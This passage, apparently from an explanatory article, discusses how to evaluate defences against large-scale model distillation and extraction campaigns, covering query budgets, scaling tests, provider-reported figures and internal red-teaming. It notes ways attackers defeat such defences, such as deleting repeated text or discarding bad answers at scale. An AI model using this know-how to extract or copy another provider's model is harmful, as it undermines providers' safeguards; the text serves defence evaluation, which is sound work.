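The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account. At that rate, one or two accounts would use up the benchmark's usual budget of 1,000 queries. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges are about 15,000 times the benchmark's largest budget.

Small tests can reveal obvious failures. If deleting repeated text defeats a defence at 5,000 queries, the defence won't stop a lab that can send millions. Such a lab can also discard bad answers and still have plenty left.

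Failing to find a mark at 1,000 queries is much weaker evidence about a large campaign, because a copy trained on a million marked answers is far more likely to pick up the pattern. Traffic detectors may also do better with batches larger than the benchmark's 50 queries, as MMD did in its designers' tests.

Nobody outside a large lab can easily run a test with 100 million queries, but an operator can look for a trend in smaller tests. The garden centre could train copies on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 answers and see whether the gap between copies trained on defended and undefended answers grows or shrinks. It should retune the training at each size, so that it doesn't mistake a badly trained copy for a successful defence.

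### How to read providers' own figures

Anthropic has cut the outputs that distillers collect from its models by an estimated 90 to 99%. To show how this affects the quality of the distillers' copies, it would have to train copies on the full set of outputs, a tenth of it and a hundredth of it, then compare them with the starting model. Allouah and colleagues' results suggest that Anthropic should also let the simulated attacker give more weight to the best remaining outputs.

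According to O'Shei, OpenAI's 0.2% success rate for extraction attacks comes from internal red-teaming, in which testers attack their own employer's system. Libon and colleagues' work shows that readers also need to know details such as how many attempts each tester had and which API features they could use. It also matters whether testers could change their methods after seeing what the defence blocked, because a low success rate for a fixed list of old attacks would be much weaker evidence that the defence works.

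Both figures also need an accompanying measure of harm to customers. Anthropic's false-positive rate counts only wrongly blocked requests, so it leaves out other harms, such as customers no longer being able to see the model's full reasoning.
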